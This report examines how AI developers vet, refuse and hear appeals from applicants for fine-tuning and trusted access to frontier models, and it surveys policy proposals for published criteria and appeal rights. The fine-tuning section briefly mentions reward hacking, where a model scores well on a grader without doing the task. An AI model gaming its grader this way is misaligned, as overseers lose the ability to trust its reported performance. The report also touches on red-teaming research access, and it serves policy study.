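# Transparency and appeal rights for applicants refused fine-tuning access to frontier AI models

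## Fine-tuning access and the ways an application is refused

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models usually keep them on their own servers and sell access to them. Some also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's data or goals that changes how the model behaves. Developers may offer fine-tuning only to customers they have approved, and an applicant they refuse often gets no specific reason and has no way to appeal. Several proposals would have developers publish their access criteria (the conditions an applicant must meet), send each refused applicant a statement of reasons, and allow an appeal, in which someone able to reverse the refusal reviews whether it was right.

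The value of transparency and appeal rights to an applicant would depend on why the developer refused. An application can fail at at least six points, two of which have nothing to do with the applicant's merits.

### What fine-tuning does for a customer

A company that manages contracts for other firms might want a model to read each contract and return the renewal date and a short summary of the notice clause. A general model will do this passably from written instructions. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the company supplies a few thousand contracts with the right answers, and training adjusts the model until its own answers come close to them. Microsoft also lets customers train on pairs of better and worse replies, which helps when there is no single right answer, as with the tone of a letter. Microsoft reports that Docusign, which also manages contracts, used fine-tuned models to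 cut its cost per document by more than half and double its speed, though Microsoft sells the service and is describing a satisfied customer.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts each contract, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the grader can be a simple text comparison, a piece of code, another language model, or a combination of these. Suppose the company averages two scores: 1 or 0 for the date, and a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the summary matches a lawyer's. An answer whose summary scores 0.6 gets 0.8 overall if the date is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so training pushes the model towards getting dates right. The company must also supply a second set of contracts for validation. Microsoft warns that if scores on the training and validation sets differ widely,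 the model may be "reward hacking", meaning that it scores well without doing the task, and the grader needs more work.

Firms that want to fine-tune a model have often tried cheaper options first. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the software company C3 AI, whose in-house programming system does not appear in public training data. Models that could look up the relevant documents had an 11 percent pass rate on the company's coding test. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models to around 60 percent, but each response then took about two minutes. If such a company is refused fine-tuning, it has to accept a slower and weaker product or use a different model.

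Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so developers vet the customers who ask for it. They check each customer's identity, organisation, purpose and risk before granting access.

### Who may fine-tune what at the end of 2026

OpenAI has nearly stopped offering fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes one of these on the last permitted day can expect about a week of ordinary use, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to dedicated capacity.

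Few models could be fine-tuned even before the closure. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. None of these was a frontier model by late 2026.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, offers fine-tuning of a higher-end model. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to "gated" general availability, meaning a finished product with service guarantees for approved customers only. Its instructions for getting access are inconsistent. The announcement invites newcomers to request access through the model catalogue, while the technical documentation describes access as "by invitation only" and sends interested customers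 to their account team. Customers waiting for an invitation may never learn that Microsoft considered them, whereas they could at least expect a decision if they had filed a request.

It is doubtful that the programme will outlast GPT-5. OpenAI withdraws the model from its own service on 11 December 2026, and the schedule Microsoft published in June keeps it in Foundry until 6 February 2027. Microsoft generally allows training at least until the base model is retired, and it has allowed longer for some older models. It retired the base version of GPT-4.1 in October 2026 but let existing customers continue training it until at least April 2027 and run the results until October 2027. The June schedule contained no such extension for GPT-5, so approved customers can count on training it only until early February. Microsoft is still investing in custom training, however. *What's new in Microsoft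 Foundry* (Brady, 2026) introduces a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training procedure and Microsoft supplies the computing power.

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has moved towards openness. Its service Tinker tunes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company vetted early users after the launch in October 2025. It made the service generally available two months later, with a list of models that included the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). By the time of the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Tinker had a public sign-up link and the company presented it as a service for everyone. Conditions of use now partly replace vetting. The company's *Model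 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the models it releases itself, forbids weapons work, breaches of sanctions law and the removal of safeguards for prohibited ends. Such a policy gives the company grounds to act after misuse, without screening applicants beforehand.

A refusal from Tinker would also harm an applicant less than a refusal of fine-tuning access to GPT-5, because an applicant with enough money and engineers could download the same open-weight model and train it elsewhere. Applicants can fine-tune a closed model only through its developer or a cloud company the developer has licensed.

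It is less clear what fine-tuning access Anthropic, Google and Amazon offered in December 2026. Amazon opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on its cloud service Bedrock in 2024, and Google let cloud customers tune its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. Both offerings may have changed since, given that OpenAI went from open sign-up to near-closure within two months.

Fine-tuning programmes, which control who may retrain a model, are easy to confuse with trusted-access programmes, which let vetted customers use capabilities or relaxed safeguards that others do not get. OpenAI, for example, is retiring a cybersecurity model and tells its users to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that different customers have access to different models. Microsoft's catalogue also lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview". Much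 of the public evidence on how AI companies vet people comes from trusted-access programmes and applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

### From the form to the trained model

Suppose the contract company now applies to tune a closed model.

A company may find that the developer has closed fine-tuning to everyone, as OpenAI will have done from 6 January. The developer has not assessed the company, so a single public notice can explain the refusal to all applicants, and an appeal would have nothing to examine. Advance warning is more useful. OpenAI gave its active customers eight months, but organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on the day it announced the change. Customers also want to know what happens to work they have already paid for. One in the forum thread asked whether retirement of the base model meant that the money spent on tuning it was wasted.

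Even if the offer is open, the company may be ineligible under a fixed rule. Microsoft, for example, gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o. For models it is phasing out, it defines an "existing customer" by subscription, so a new subscription does not inherit access even if it belongs to the same organisation. A long-standing customer that had reorganised its accounts could therefore fail the test. A useful explanation of such a refusal names the rule and the fact in the company's record that made it ineligible. A clerk can correct an error in the record, but if the record is right and the rule is foolish, the company needs someone with authority to make an exception. That is a different request from asking whether the rule was correctly applied. Some obstacles lie inside the customer's own organisation. Microsoft lets an employee with a "user" role train a model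 but reserves deployment for "owners", and an appeal to Microsoft would not change who holds which role.

An application may also be refused because it fails an identity check. A registration number may not match the company's name, a scan may be unreadable, or a director may share a name with somebody on a sanctions list. The applicant usually has the evidence to resolve the problem and only needs to know which check failed. Reapplication is enough to fix a bad scan. It means submitting a new application, which the developer judges without deciding whether the earlier refusal was right. Reapplication does not help the director, because the same match will come up each time until a person compares the two records and marks them as different people.

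A refusal because the purpose looks risky is a judgement, and it is the hardest of the six to handle. The contract company is unlikely to be refused for this reason, but a toxicology laboratory or a firm that tests clients' computer security might be, since an honest description of its work resembles what a dangerous customer would want. To answer the refusal, the laboratory has to know what worried the reviewer: the subject, the training data, the intended users, or a lack of proof that the laboratory is what it claims to be. But an impostor (an applicant who hides a harmful purpose or a false identity to get approved) can learn from the same details what to conceal next time. The fitting remedy is a second reviewer who can consider new evidence and reverse the decision or approve a narrower project.

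An applicant who passes all these checks may still be refused for lack of capacity. A developer can easily explain a shortage in numbers. Microsoft sets quotas for running models, as distinct from training them, by subscription, region, model and deployment type, and gives customers a tool to look up where capacity exists. A developer could similarly give applicants for training a place in a queue and an expected date. An appeal could at most review the order of the queue. However, a developer that distrusts an applicant may find it easier to cite a lack of capacity than to give the true reason, leaving the applicant to wait for a place that never comes.

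Even after a customer is approved, a training job can fail a safety check. The developer may examine the training data before the job starts, or test the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Jobs can also stop for ordinary technical reasons. In Microsoft's service, a reinforcement job fails if the customer's grading code produces too many errors, and it pauses once costs reach $5,000, after which the customer may resume it. In a safety failure, by contrast, the developer objects to a particular data set or model, which the customer has already spent money preparing. If the contract company's files include agreements for the sale of weapons, an automatic filter could plausibly flag them. The company would want to know which files were flagged, so that it could remove them and train again, or ask a person to confirm that they are sales contracts rather than weapons manuals.

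If a developer answers all six situations with the same "not approved", applicants have to guess which one applies, and a wrong guess wastes effort on both sides. Applicants will appeal against closures, reapply after sanctions matches, and wait after refusals based on risk.

### False refusals and false approvals

A developer makes a false refusal when it refuses an applicant it should have approved, and a false approval when it approves one it should have refused. These terms apply to the checks on eligibility, identity and purpose and, by extension, to the safety check on a training job. They do not apply when the offer is closed or the queue is full, because the developer has then made no finding about the applicant that could be mistaken.

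Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 980 are honest and 20 are impostors. The developer gives each a risk score and refuses everyone who scores above a threshold. Replacing a lenient threshold with a strict one raises the refusal rate from 5 to 20 percent for honest applicants and from 60 to 90 percent for impostors.

| | Lenient line | Strict line |
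|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants approved | 931 | 784 |
| Honest applicants refused (false refusals) | 49 | 196 |
| Impostors refused | 12 | 18 |
| Impostors approved (false approvals) | 8 | 2 |

Moving to the strict line prevents 6 false approvals and causes 147 more false refusals, or about 25 for each impostor stopped. That may be reasonable if one impostor could do grave harm, and unreasonable if the worst likely outcome is spam. Under the strict line, 196 of the 214 refused applicants, about 92 percent, are honest, more because impostors are rare than because the check is clumsy. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants were impostors, moving to the strict line would cause only 2 false refusals for each false approval prevented, and fewer than half of those refused would be honest. How strict vetting ought to be therefore depends on the share of impostors among applicants, which an outsider cannot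 observe and a developer can only estimate.

Developers are also more likely to discover a false approval, which may come to light through misuse, than a false refusal. When an honest project is refused, it never runs, so there is little evidence of what it would have achieved. A company that adjusts its criteria in response to the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become stricter.

The developer has to trade false refusals against false approvals only while it works from the same information. Calling a laboratory's director or looking at its published work might both clear honest applicants and expose impostors, but running such checks on all 1,000 applicants would be expensive. An appeals process limits them to applicants the developer has already refused. Suppose that all 214 applicants refused under the strict line appeal, and that reviewers approve 150 honest applicants and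 2 impostors. The developer ends with 46 false refusals and 4 false approvals, fewer of both than under the lenient line. This result depends on reviewers getting information that the first check lacked, and on honest applicants being better than impostors at supplying it. If impostors argue their cases just as well, allowing appeals has the same effect as loosening the line, but takes longer.

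## What developers tell the applicants they refuse

Honest applicants can supply the information missing from a first check only if they know what went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish instructions for people applying to their vetting programmes, and some of these instructions cover refusals. Staff may tell an applicant more than the company promises in writing, but applicants can rely only on the written promise.

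Microsoft's approval process for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 is the only programme in the table below that governs fine-tuning. OpenAI no longer takes new fine-tuning customers. Two other programmes, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, relax safeguards so that approved security professionals meet fewer refusals when they ask a model for help with tasks such as confirming that an attack on their own software works. Daybreak's higher tier, Daybreak Red, also gives access to specialised security models that other customers cannot use. Organisations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use the company's mainline models for biology, but the form does not offer model training. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the remaining procedure, a general check of identity and business records that the company may require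 before a customer can use certain products, features or models.

| Programme | What approval gives | Criteria | Decision time | Reasons | Reapplication | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: GPT-5 fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | None published | None published | None promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI: organisation verification | Entry to certain products and models | Documents listed, eligibility rules not | None published | Common causes listed, no details of a specific decision | Only if the notice offers it | Only if the notice offers it |
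| OpenAI: Daybreak | Fewer refusals in security work, plus specialised models in the higher tier | Fixed account rules and broad factors | None published | None for a failed verification | Only if the site offers another attempt | None, and support staff cannot override a result |
| OpenAI: biology research | Biology work on mainline models | Four broad requirements | None published | None promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
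| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Fewer blocks in security work | Accepted evidence listed by tier | Target of two days or two weeks, none for the top tier | None promised | After seven days | None promised |

### Criteria

Microsoft gives conflicting instructions on how to request access to GPT-5 fine-tuning. It does not publish what kind of company it approves, whether the applicant's purpose or training data affects the decision, or who makes it. A firm without an account team cannot tell whether Microsoft would consider its request.

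Microsoft publishes more about its Limited Access services, which include cloned voices, face identification and permission to switch off content filters on OpenAI's models. In a 2025 version of its FAQ, Microsoft restricted these services to "managed" customers, those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and to purposes listed on the application form. It rejected forms sent from personal email addresses. It could not accept requests to become a managed customer, though it invited other firms to apply in case it opened a programme for them. Customers who want to turn off the filters must still have an account team or belong to an eligible programme. These rules shut out many small firms, but firms can read them before applying. Microsoft does not say whether the same rules apply to GPT-5 fine-tuning.

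OpenAI is exact about the technical conditions for Daybreak. An individual must be at least 18, live in a supported region, pay for an eligible plan and register a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI lists two models of key that it does not accept, the TrustKey T110 and T120. It is much vaguer about how it judges applicants. OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't say how much each factor matters, so an independent researcher who meets the technical conditions can't tell whether their ability to strengthen that ecosystem is enough.

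The biology form has the same weakness, because most working laboratories could claim to meet its requirements. OpenAI asks for a complete and accurate application, a verifiable identity and affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and willingness to supply further documents on request. For its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety and security controls, and admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with it.

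Anthropic publishes far more. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity and describing their work. Organisations also verify their business and attest that they use multi-factor sign-in and replace their API keys (the codes their software uses to connect) at least every seven days.

Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission. They must also attest to background checks and control of their staff's devices, among other things, and the documents they need depend on the type of organisation. A testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old,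 public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the last 12 months. The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids. An applicant must show that it has authority to test them and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

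A testing firm founded eight months ago that has no accreditation, vulnerability credit or similar proof can see from the list that it is too young. Criteria this precise give a firm some of the information that a statement of reasons would, before it applies. (An impostor can read the same list, and some items would be easier to fake than others.) But Anthropic warns that meeting a description does not guarantee approval, and a firm that meets every condition and is still refused cannot learn why from the list.

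Programmes that give academics access to AI usually state some criteria too. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public documents of schemes that offer researchers frontier models, credits or computing power. Of 15 candidates captured on 19 September 2026, ten qualified: six run by frontier developers, one by a public agency and three by universities or a consortium. Of the other five, three had closed to applications and two did not explicitly mention AI. Two model-assisted passes coded each scheme on ten points, without access to each other's results. Both found that nine of the ten schemes had at least one explicit eligibility condition and that five admitted only certain types of institution.

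One condition was enough for a scheme to count, so nine out of ten is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's biology form would pass easily. The two passes counted 54 and 37 conditions and matched exactly on only three schemes, largely because a long form can count as one requirement or as many. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden prerequisites but found three. Schemes more often omitted information about what happens after an award. For example, six did not state how long access lasts.

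The study did not code for decision times, reasons or appeals, so it cannot show how these schemes treat the applicants they refuse. It also does not concern fine-tuning. Lavinda does recommend publishing an appeal or escalation path, but for universities, which may have to authorise a researcher's use of an award. After winning a workspace for a research team, Lavinda asked the university whether students could use it and had received no substantive answer 18 days later.

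### Decision times

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though it warns that demand is slowing Red Team decisions. It has set no target for Specialized Access. Applicants can check their status online, and Anthropic tells them that they do not need to reapply or contact support if a review overruns. If an organisation applies for a higher tier and already qualifies for a lower one, it gets the lower one while it waits, which reduces the harm from a delay or refusal.

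Anthropic owes applicants nothing if it misses a target. Still, a firm that has heard nothing three weeks into a review meant to take two days can reasonably suspect that something is wrong. A Daybreak applicant has no target to compare against, because OpenAI says only that the verification step may be quick and that final timing depends on a broader review. OpenAI gives no timing for organisation verification or biology access. Microsoft quoted 5 to 10 business days for Limited Access services, so it can evidently estimate review times, but it publishes no figure for GPT-5 fine-tuning.

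Anthropic's AI for Science programme, one of the ten schemes Lavinda studied, gives successful researchers up to $20,000 in credits. Unsuccessful applicants normally get no reply; Anthropic says it receives too many applications to answer them individually. Under the official rules, Anthropic awards the credits to the highest-scoring eligible applications, and its decisions are "final and binding". This is tolerable for a competition with a limited number of prizes, particularly since unsuccessful researchers can still buy credits. A company that gets no reply to its request to fine-tune a closed model usually can't buy that access instead.

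### Reasons

OpenAI lists six common causes of failure in organisation verification:

- The information is incomplete or wrong, or does not match the account or documents.
- The identity document is expired, blurred, damaged or altered.
- The portrait is obstructed or does not match the applicant's selfie.
- The document is of a kind OpenAI does not accept, such as a scan or a student card.
- The organisation does not meet current eligibility requirements.
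- A technical problem occurred during submission.

It adds that no further details about a specific decision are available.

Applicants can check most of this for themselves. The contract company from the earlier example might notice that it applied under its trading name instead of the name on the official register. If its papers are in order, the likely causes are ineligibility, in which case it should stop applying, and a technical problem, in which case it should try again. OpenAI also leaves risk screening off the list, although it says elsewhere in the same instructions that a business review may include it. A director who shares a name with somebody on a sanctions list could go through all six causes without finding the right one, unless "eligibility requirements" is meant to cover risk screening.

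One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum illustrates the difficulty, but not how common it is. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes applying as an individual to the programme that OpenAI now calls Daybreak. Persona, the contractor that checks identity documents, accepted the researcher's documents. OpenAI's site then displayed a message that the identity check might have failed or the account might be ineligible, and invited another attempt. The researcher tried four or five times. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not support retries or appeals. After a second complaint, they moved the discussion to a private support ticket.

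The researcher blamed a bug, possibly triggered by an earlier application mistakenly made on behalf of an organisation. The researcher also reported that a colleague had got through after a few tries on different devices. Outsiders cannot tell whether a bug was the cause. If it was, an employee who could see both applications might have solved the problem in minutes. If OpenAI instead had doubts about the researcher, its site should not have suggested trying again.

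OpenAI explains some decisions in Daybreak. When a user loses access because a plan or security setting no longer qualifies, OpenAI sends a notice that identifies the requirement, and an eligibility page shows what to fix. Approved customers can also ask support staff about a single blocked request if they send the error message, the time and a brief description of the task. An applicant who fails verification gets no such help, and support staff cannot grant access, change the result or describe the checks behind it. Security may be part of the reason, since learning which identity check failed could help an attacker more than learning that a hardware key is missing.

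Anthropic does not promise to give reasons when it refuses an applicant to the Cyber Verification Program. It says it will email either a decision or a request for more information. Such a request can help an applicant more than reasons for a refusal would, because it identifies what is missing while the applicant can still supply it. But Anthropic does not promise to send one before every refusal, so some applicants may be refused with no earlier request and no explanation.

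Applicants who fail only the identity check are better off. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists typical causes of failure as a blurred photograph, an expired document, a wrong registration number or a technical fault. Applicants get several attempts, and if these run out they can fill in a help form and Anthropic will "take a look". Anthropic uses Persona for these checks, as OpenAI does for businesses that apply to Daybreak. Anthropic's staff can open Persona's records when needed, for instance to review an appeal. OpenAI's unwillingness to review a result therefore seems to come from its own policy or staffing rather than from an unavoidable limit of using an outside contractor.

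### Second attempts and appeals

Applicants refused by the Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends this if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, and suggests checking that the application came from the right account. It is easy to use the wrong one because a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts count as separate organisations. Applicants cannot edit or withdraw a submitted application, so correcting an error may mean waiting for the refusal and then another week. Reapplying is probably as good as an appeal for fixing such mistakes.

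It works less well when the mistake is Anthropic's. If a reviewer misreads a client reference, the testing firm can only send the same file again, because its evidence was already good. Anthropic doesn't say whether a different person will read it, or whether that person will know about the earlier refusal. It also doesn't describe any further step for a firm it refuses twice.

Microsoft's Limited Access rules also let refused applicants resubmit "after addressing the reasons for initial denial", according to a newer version of the questions and answers copied on another website. Microsoft does not promise to tell applicants those reasons. It tells them to review the eligibility criteria, confirm that they are managed customers and talk to their account team.

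It is unclear whether applicants can appeal a failed organisation verification at OpenAI. OpenAI says that if an appeal is available, applicants will find it explained in the notice or the product. But it also says that nobody can manually override a result, and an appeal needs a reviewer who can reverse the refusal. Both statements could be true if only support staff lack that power, or if the appeal just runs the automatic checks again. OpenAI also lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, and warns that multiple verifications may lead to a block. The warning is presumably meant for people who verify several accounts, but nervous applicants could easily think it applies to second attempts and hesitate to retry.

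Organisations have a better chance than individuals of reaching somebody who can help. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a business fills in a form, completes Persona's business verification and waits for OpenAI's internal checks of eligibility and suitability. If its eligibility then appears incorrect, it can send its OpenAI account team a correction request describing the current and intended set-up. OpenAI designed this route for mistakes in setting up access and does not call it an appeal, but it brings the case to an employee who can look at the records, whereas an individual has only the support desk. Microsoft's reliance on account teams for GPT-5 fine-tuning probably has a similar effect, because a large customer can telephone someone and ask what happened.

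OpenAI's biology terms do not mention reapplication or appeal. Their provisions on withdrawing access place most of the obligations on the customer, who must report misuse or suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours and, with few exceptions, cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if somebody uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Anthropic also keeps sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access to its security programme, but ties that discretion to activity that violates its policies.

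Under all three OpenAI and Anthropic procedures that address existing access, refused applicants keep it. The harm is therefore the loss of what the new access would have allowed. For the contract company, that would be the difference between the general model it can already use and a fine-tuned one.

### The fault in Daybreak's verification

OpenAI has admitted to one failure in its vetting. It says it corrected a technical issue in the verification process for Daybreak and removed access from the affected individual accounts. All were in Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two tiers. OpenAI wrote, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption."

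OpenAI has not said how many people lost access, what the fault was or how long it lasted. The order of events suggests that the system had approved people without checking them properly, and that OpenAI was trying to undo possible false approvals. If so, it also removed access from honest users who would have passed a proper check. OpenAI asks the people it emailed to verify again and reapply. It will judge them under its current requirements and does not guarantee that they will regain access. A researcher approved under earlier rules could lose access through OpenAI's mistake and fail to regain it because the rules had changed.

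Unlike ordinary applicants, these users can reply to the email with details if they cannot restart verification, or if they finish it and still lack access. Their replies also help OpenAI, because applicants who know their documents are good are among the first to notice when a check goes wrong. Support staff who can only repeat the result will miss some of these warnings, or treat them as complaints from people who should have failed.

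### Appeals against other decisions

OpenAI does offer appeals to creators of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. If OpenAI stops a creator from sharing one because it may break usage policies or brand guidelines, the creator can edit it and try again, or appeal where that option is available. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* directs creators to a link in the notification email, or to a web form if they cannot find it. During the review, creators may still be able to use the GPT privately, but they must cancel the appeal to edit it. OpenAI emails the outcome and, if the appeal succeeds, explains how to share the GPT.

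This appeal process goes further than anything OpenAI promises applicants refused access to Daybreak, but it has gaps. OpenAI gives no time limit and does not say who conducts the review. Under the heading for denied appeals, it repeats the paragraph about approved ones, so creators are not told what happens if they lose. They can appeal only policy and moderation decisions, and an appeal cannot make an ineligible account eligible. The process may not be needed for much longer because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 for Enterprise workspaces.

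Anthropic also offers appeals, but to people who already have accounts. A banned user can sign in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to the team that enforces Anthropic's policies. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can click a button to request a review, and users who think a warning was mistaken can email the company. Applicants refused by Anthropic's security programme can submit a new application after seven days.

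There are reasons to treat banned users and refused applicants differently. A ban takes away something the user already has, which may include a service that a business depends on. The company also has a record of what the user did that a reviewer can examine. When a developer refuses an applicant, it is predicting what a stranger would do, and a second reviewer may have no better basis for the prediction than the first. That argument is weakest for failed identity checks and misapplied rules, because a reviewer can settle these factual questions by looking at the documents.

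### Refusal and reversal rates

None of these programmes' documents gives the number of applications, the share refused or the share of refused applicants who later gained access. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program therefore cannot tell whether it refuses one in twenty or one in two, and neither can anyone trying to judge whether its criteria are too strict.

The closest published figures are for account bans. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and a little over one reversal for every ten appeals. These ratios are approximate because some of the appeals may have been against earlier bans.

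The ratio doesn't show that a tenth of the bans were mistaken, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, and many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing. But some users with a good case will not have appealed either. The ratio is even less informative about vetting, where the applicants are different and the company has less evidence about them. The figures do show that Anthropic can count appeals and reversals, and is willing to publish the totals, when it has an appeals process.

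Anthropic could publish something similar for its security programme without creating an appeal, by counting the refused applicants it approves on a second attempt. A high number might mean that the first reviews wrongly refused many honest firms, or that impostors had learned in a week what to change. To tell which, Anthropic would have to compare how often applicants approved at once and those approved on reapplication later misused their access.

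## Proposals for published criteria, reasons and appeals

The fullest proposals for explaining refusals and allowing appeals come from people who test AI models for flaws, not from companies that want to fine-tune them. Later proposals would give similar rights to developers facing government review, or set fairer criteria for companies vetting their customers. Most of these proposals cover a commercial applicant such as the contract company only partly or not at all.

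### Access for researchers

Researchers who test a model's safety often have to make it misbehave, which the developer's terms usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended.

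A company that makes the technical commitment needs a way to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it could let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access, and give each organisation its own API key so that the company can trace misuse. A company unwilling to share the decision could instead adopt "clearly codified selection criteria", guarantee a response within a certain time and justify each outcome. It would also run an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and let the wider research community see the criteria and results. The explicit right of appeal is for researchers whose work a company has suspended, whereas applicants would get a deadline and a justification.

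The evidence behind these requests is partly anecdotal. In informal discussions, Longpre's team and their colleagues reported that applicants without contacts at a company might never hear back, and that knowing OpenAI employees seemed to help. The team acknowledges that this sample leaves out people the obstacles deterred. The researchers also compared seven companies' written policies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to offer appeals. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or justification, who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

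Developers have since met some of the requests. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic, where Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process in 2024, now publishes the number of account bans it overturns. Refused applicants have gained less, since neither company promises them reasons. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes both companies' research programmes as tied to single projects. Anthropic requires a new application for further access, and OpenAI decides whether researchers may apply again, so each new project could bring another unexplained refusal.

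*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, repeats the call for justifications, independent reviewers and guaranteed response times when a company suspends an account. It also proposes a fast track for researchers and a special research service that includes the ability to fine-tune. At the time, as the report noted, many developers already sold fine-tuning through their ordinary services, so researchers had little need of a right to it. OpenAI's near-closure of fine-tuning has made this part of the proposal more important.

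Harrington and Vermeulen also argue that developers should not be "the final arbiter" of which researchers get privileged access. An independent body, perhaps a public research programme or a government AI safety institute, would select the researchers instead. This scheme would suit a university team that wanted to fine-tune a model to test whether its safety training survives, but not the contract company, because Harrington and Vermeulen define external researchers as people working on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission.

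### Developers facing government decisions

In the United States, developers may themselves need approval to release a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, under a framework that was still unpublished in October. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, argues that a developer that thinks a decision is wrong should get a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. De Mooy adds that the developer should be told how to get the restriction lifted and be able to appeal to another government authority.

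De Mooy does not propose the same rights for a developer's customers, and only part of the argument applies to them. De Mooy observes that a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand, and the same is true of a toxicology laboratory that a developer has refused. But a business restricted by a government may have no alternative, while a refused customer can sometimes buy a different model. A government also has other agencies that could hear an appeal, while a private company has no separate authority to review its decisions unless it appoints one.

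Another of De Mooy's questions concerns early access to models, which is closer to customer vetting. Roughly 100 organisations had been approved for early access without published eligibility criteria. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will lack the standing to negotiate a place.

### Customers seeking restricted capabilities

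Proposals for vetting customers mostly start from the danger of approving the wrong ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends restricting fine-tuning so that customers cannot add dangerous capabilities to a model without oversight. Applicants for models with such capabilities might have to submit a statement of intended use and prove their identity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would let virologists and others with legitimate needs use restricted capabilities after similar checks, and let developers withdraw access from those who try to get round the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes, so the contract company might need approval even to use such a model without tuning it. Requiring approval for more uses will produce more false refusals that need correcting.

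Some proposals for biological AI tools pay more attention to how the criteria treat honest applicants. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) call for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". They suggest stricter checks for riskier tools. A moderately low-risk tool might require only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution or group. For the riskiest tools, a reviewer would also check the applicant's identity, look at grant documents and perhaps contact a colleague who knows the project. An applicant without publications or a well-known employer could offer a reasonable explanation instead. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, similarly wants clear, objective criteria set in advance for its planned pandemic-preparedness system, so that responsible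 users anywhere in the world can gain access.

These criteria are for specialised biological tools, but fine-tuning general models requires a similarly flexible rule. A small company with an unusual but harmless reason to fine-tune a model could also fail a check designed around large institutions.

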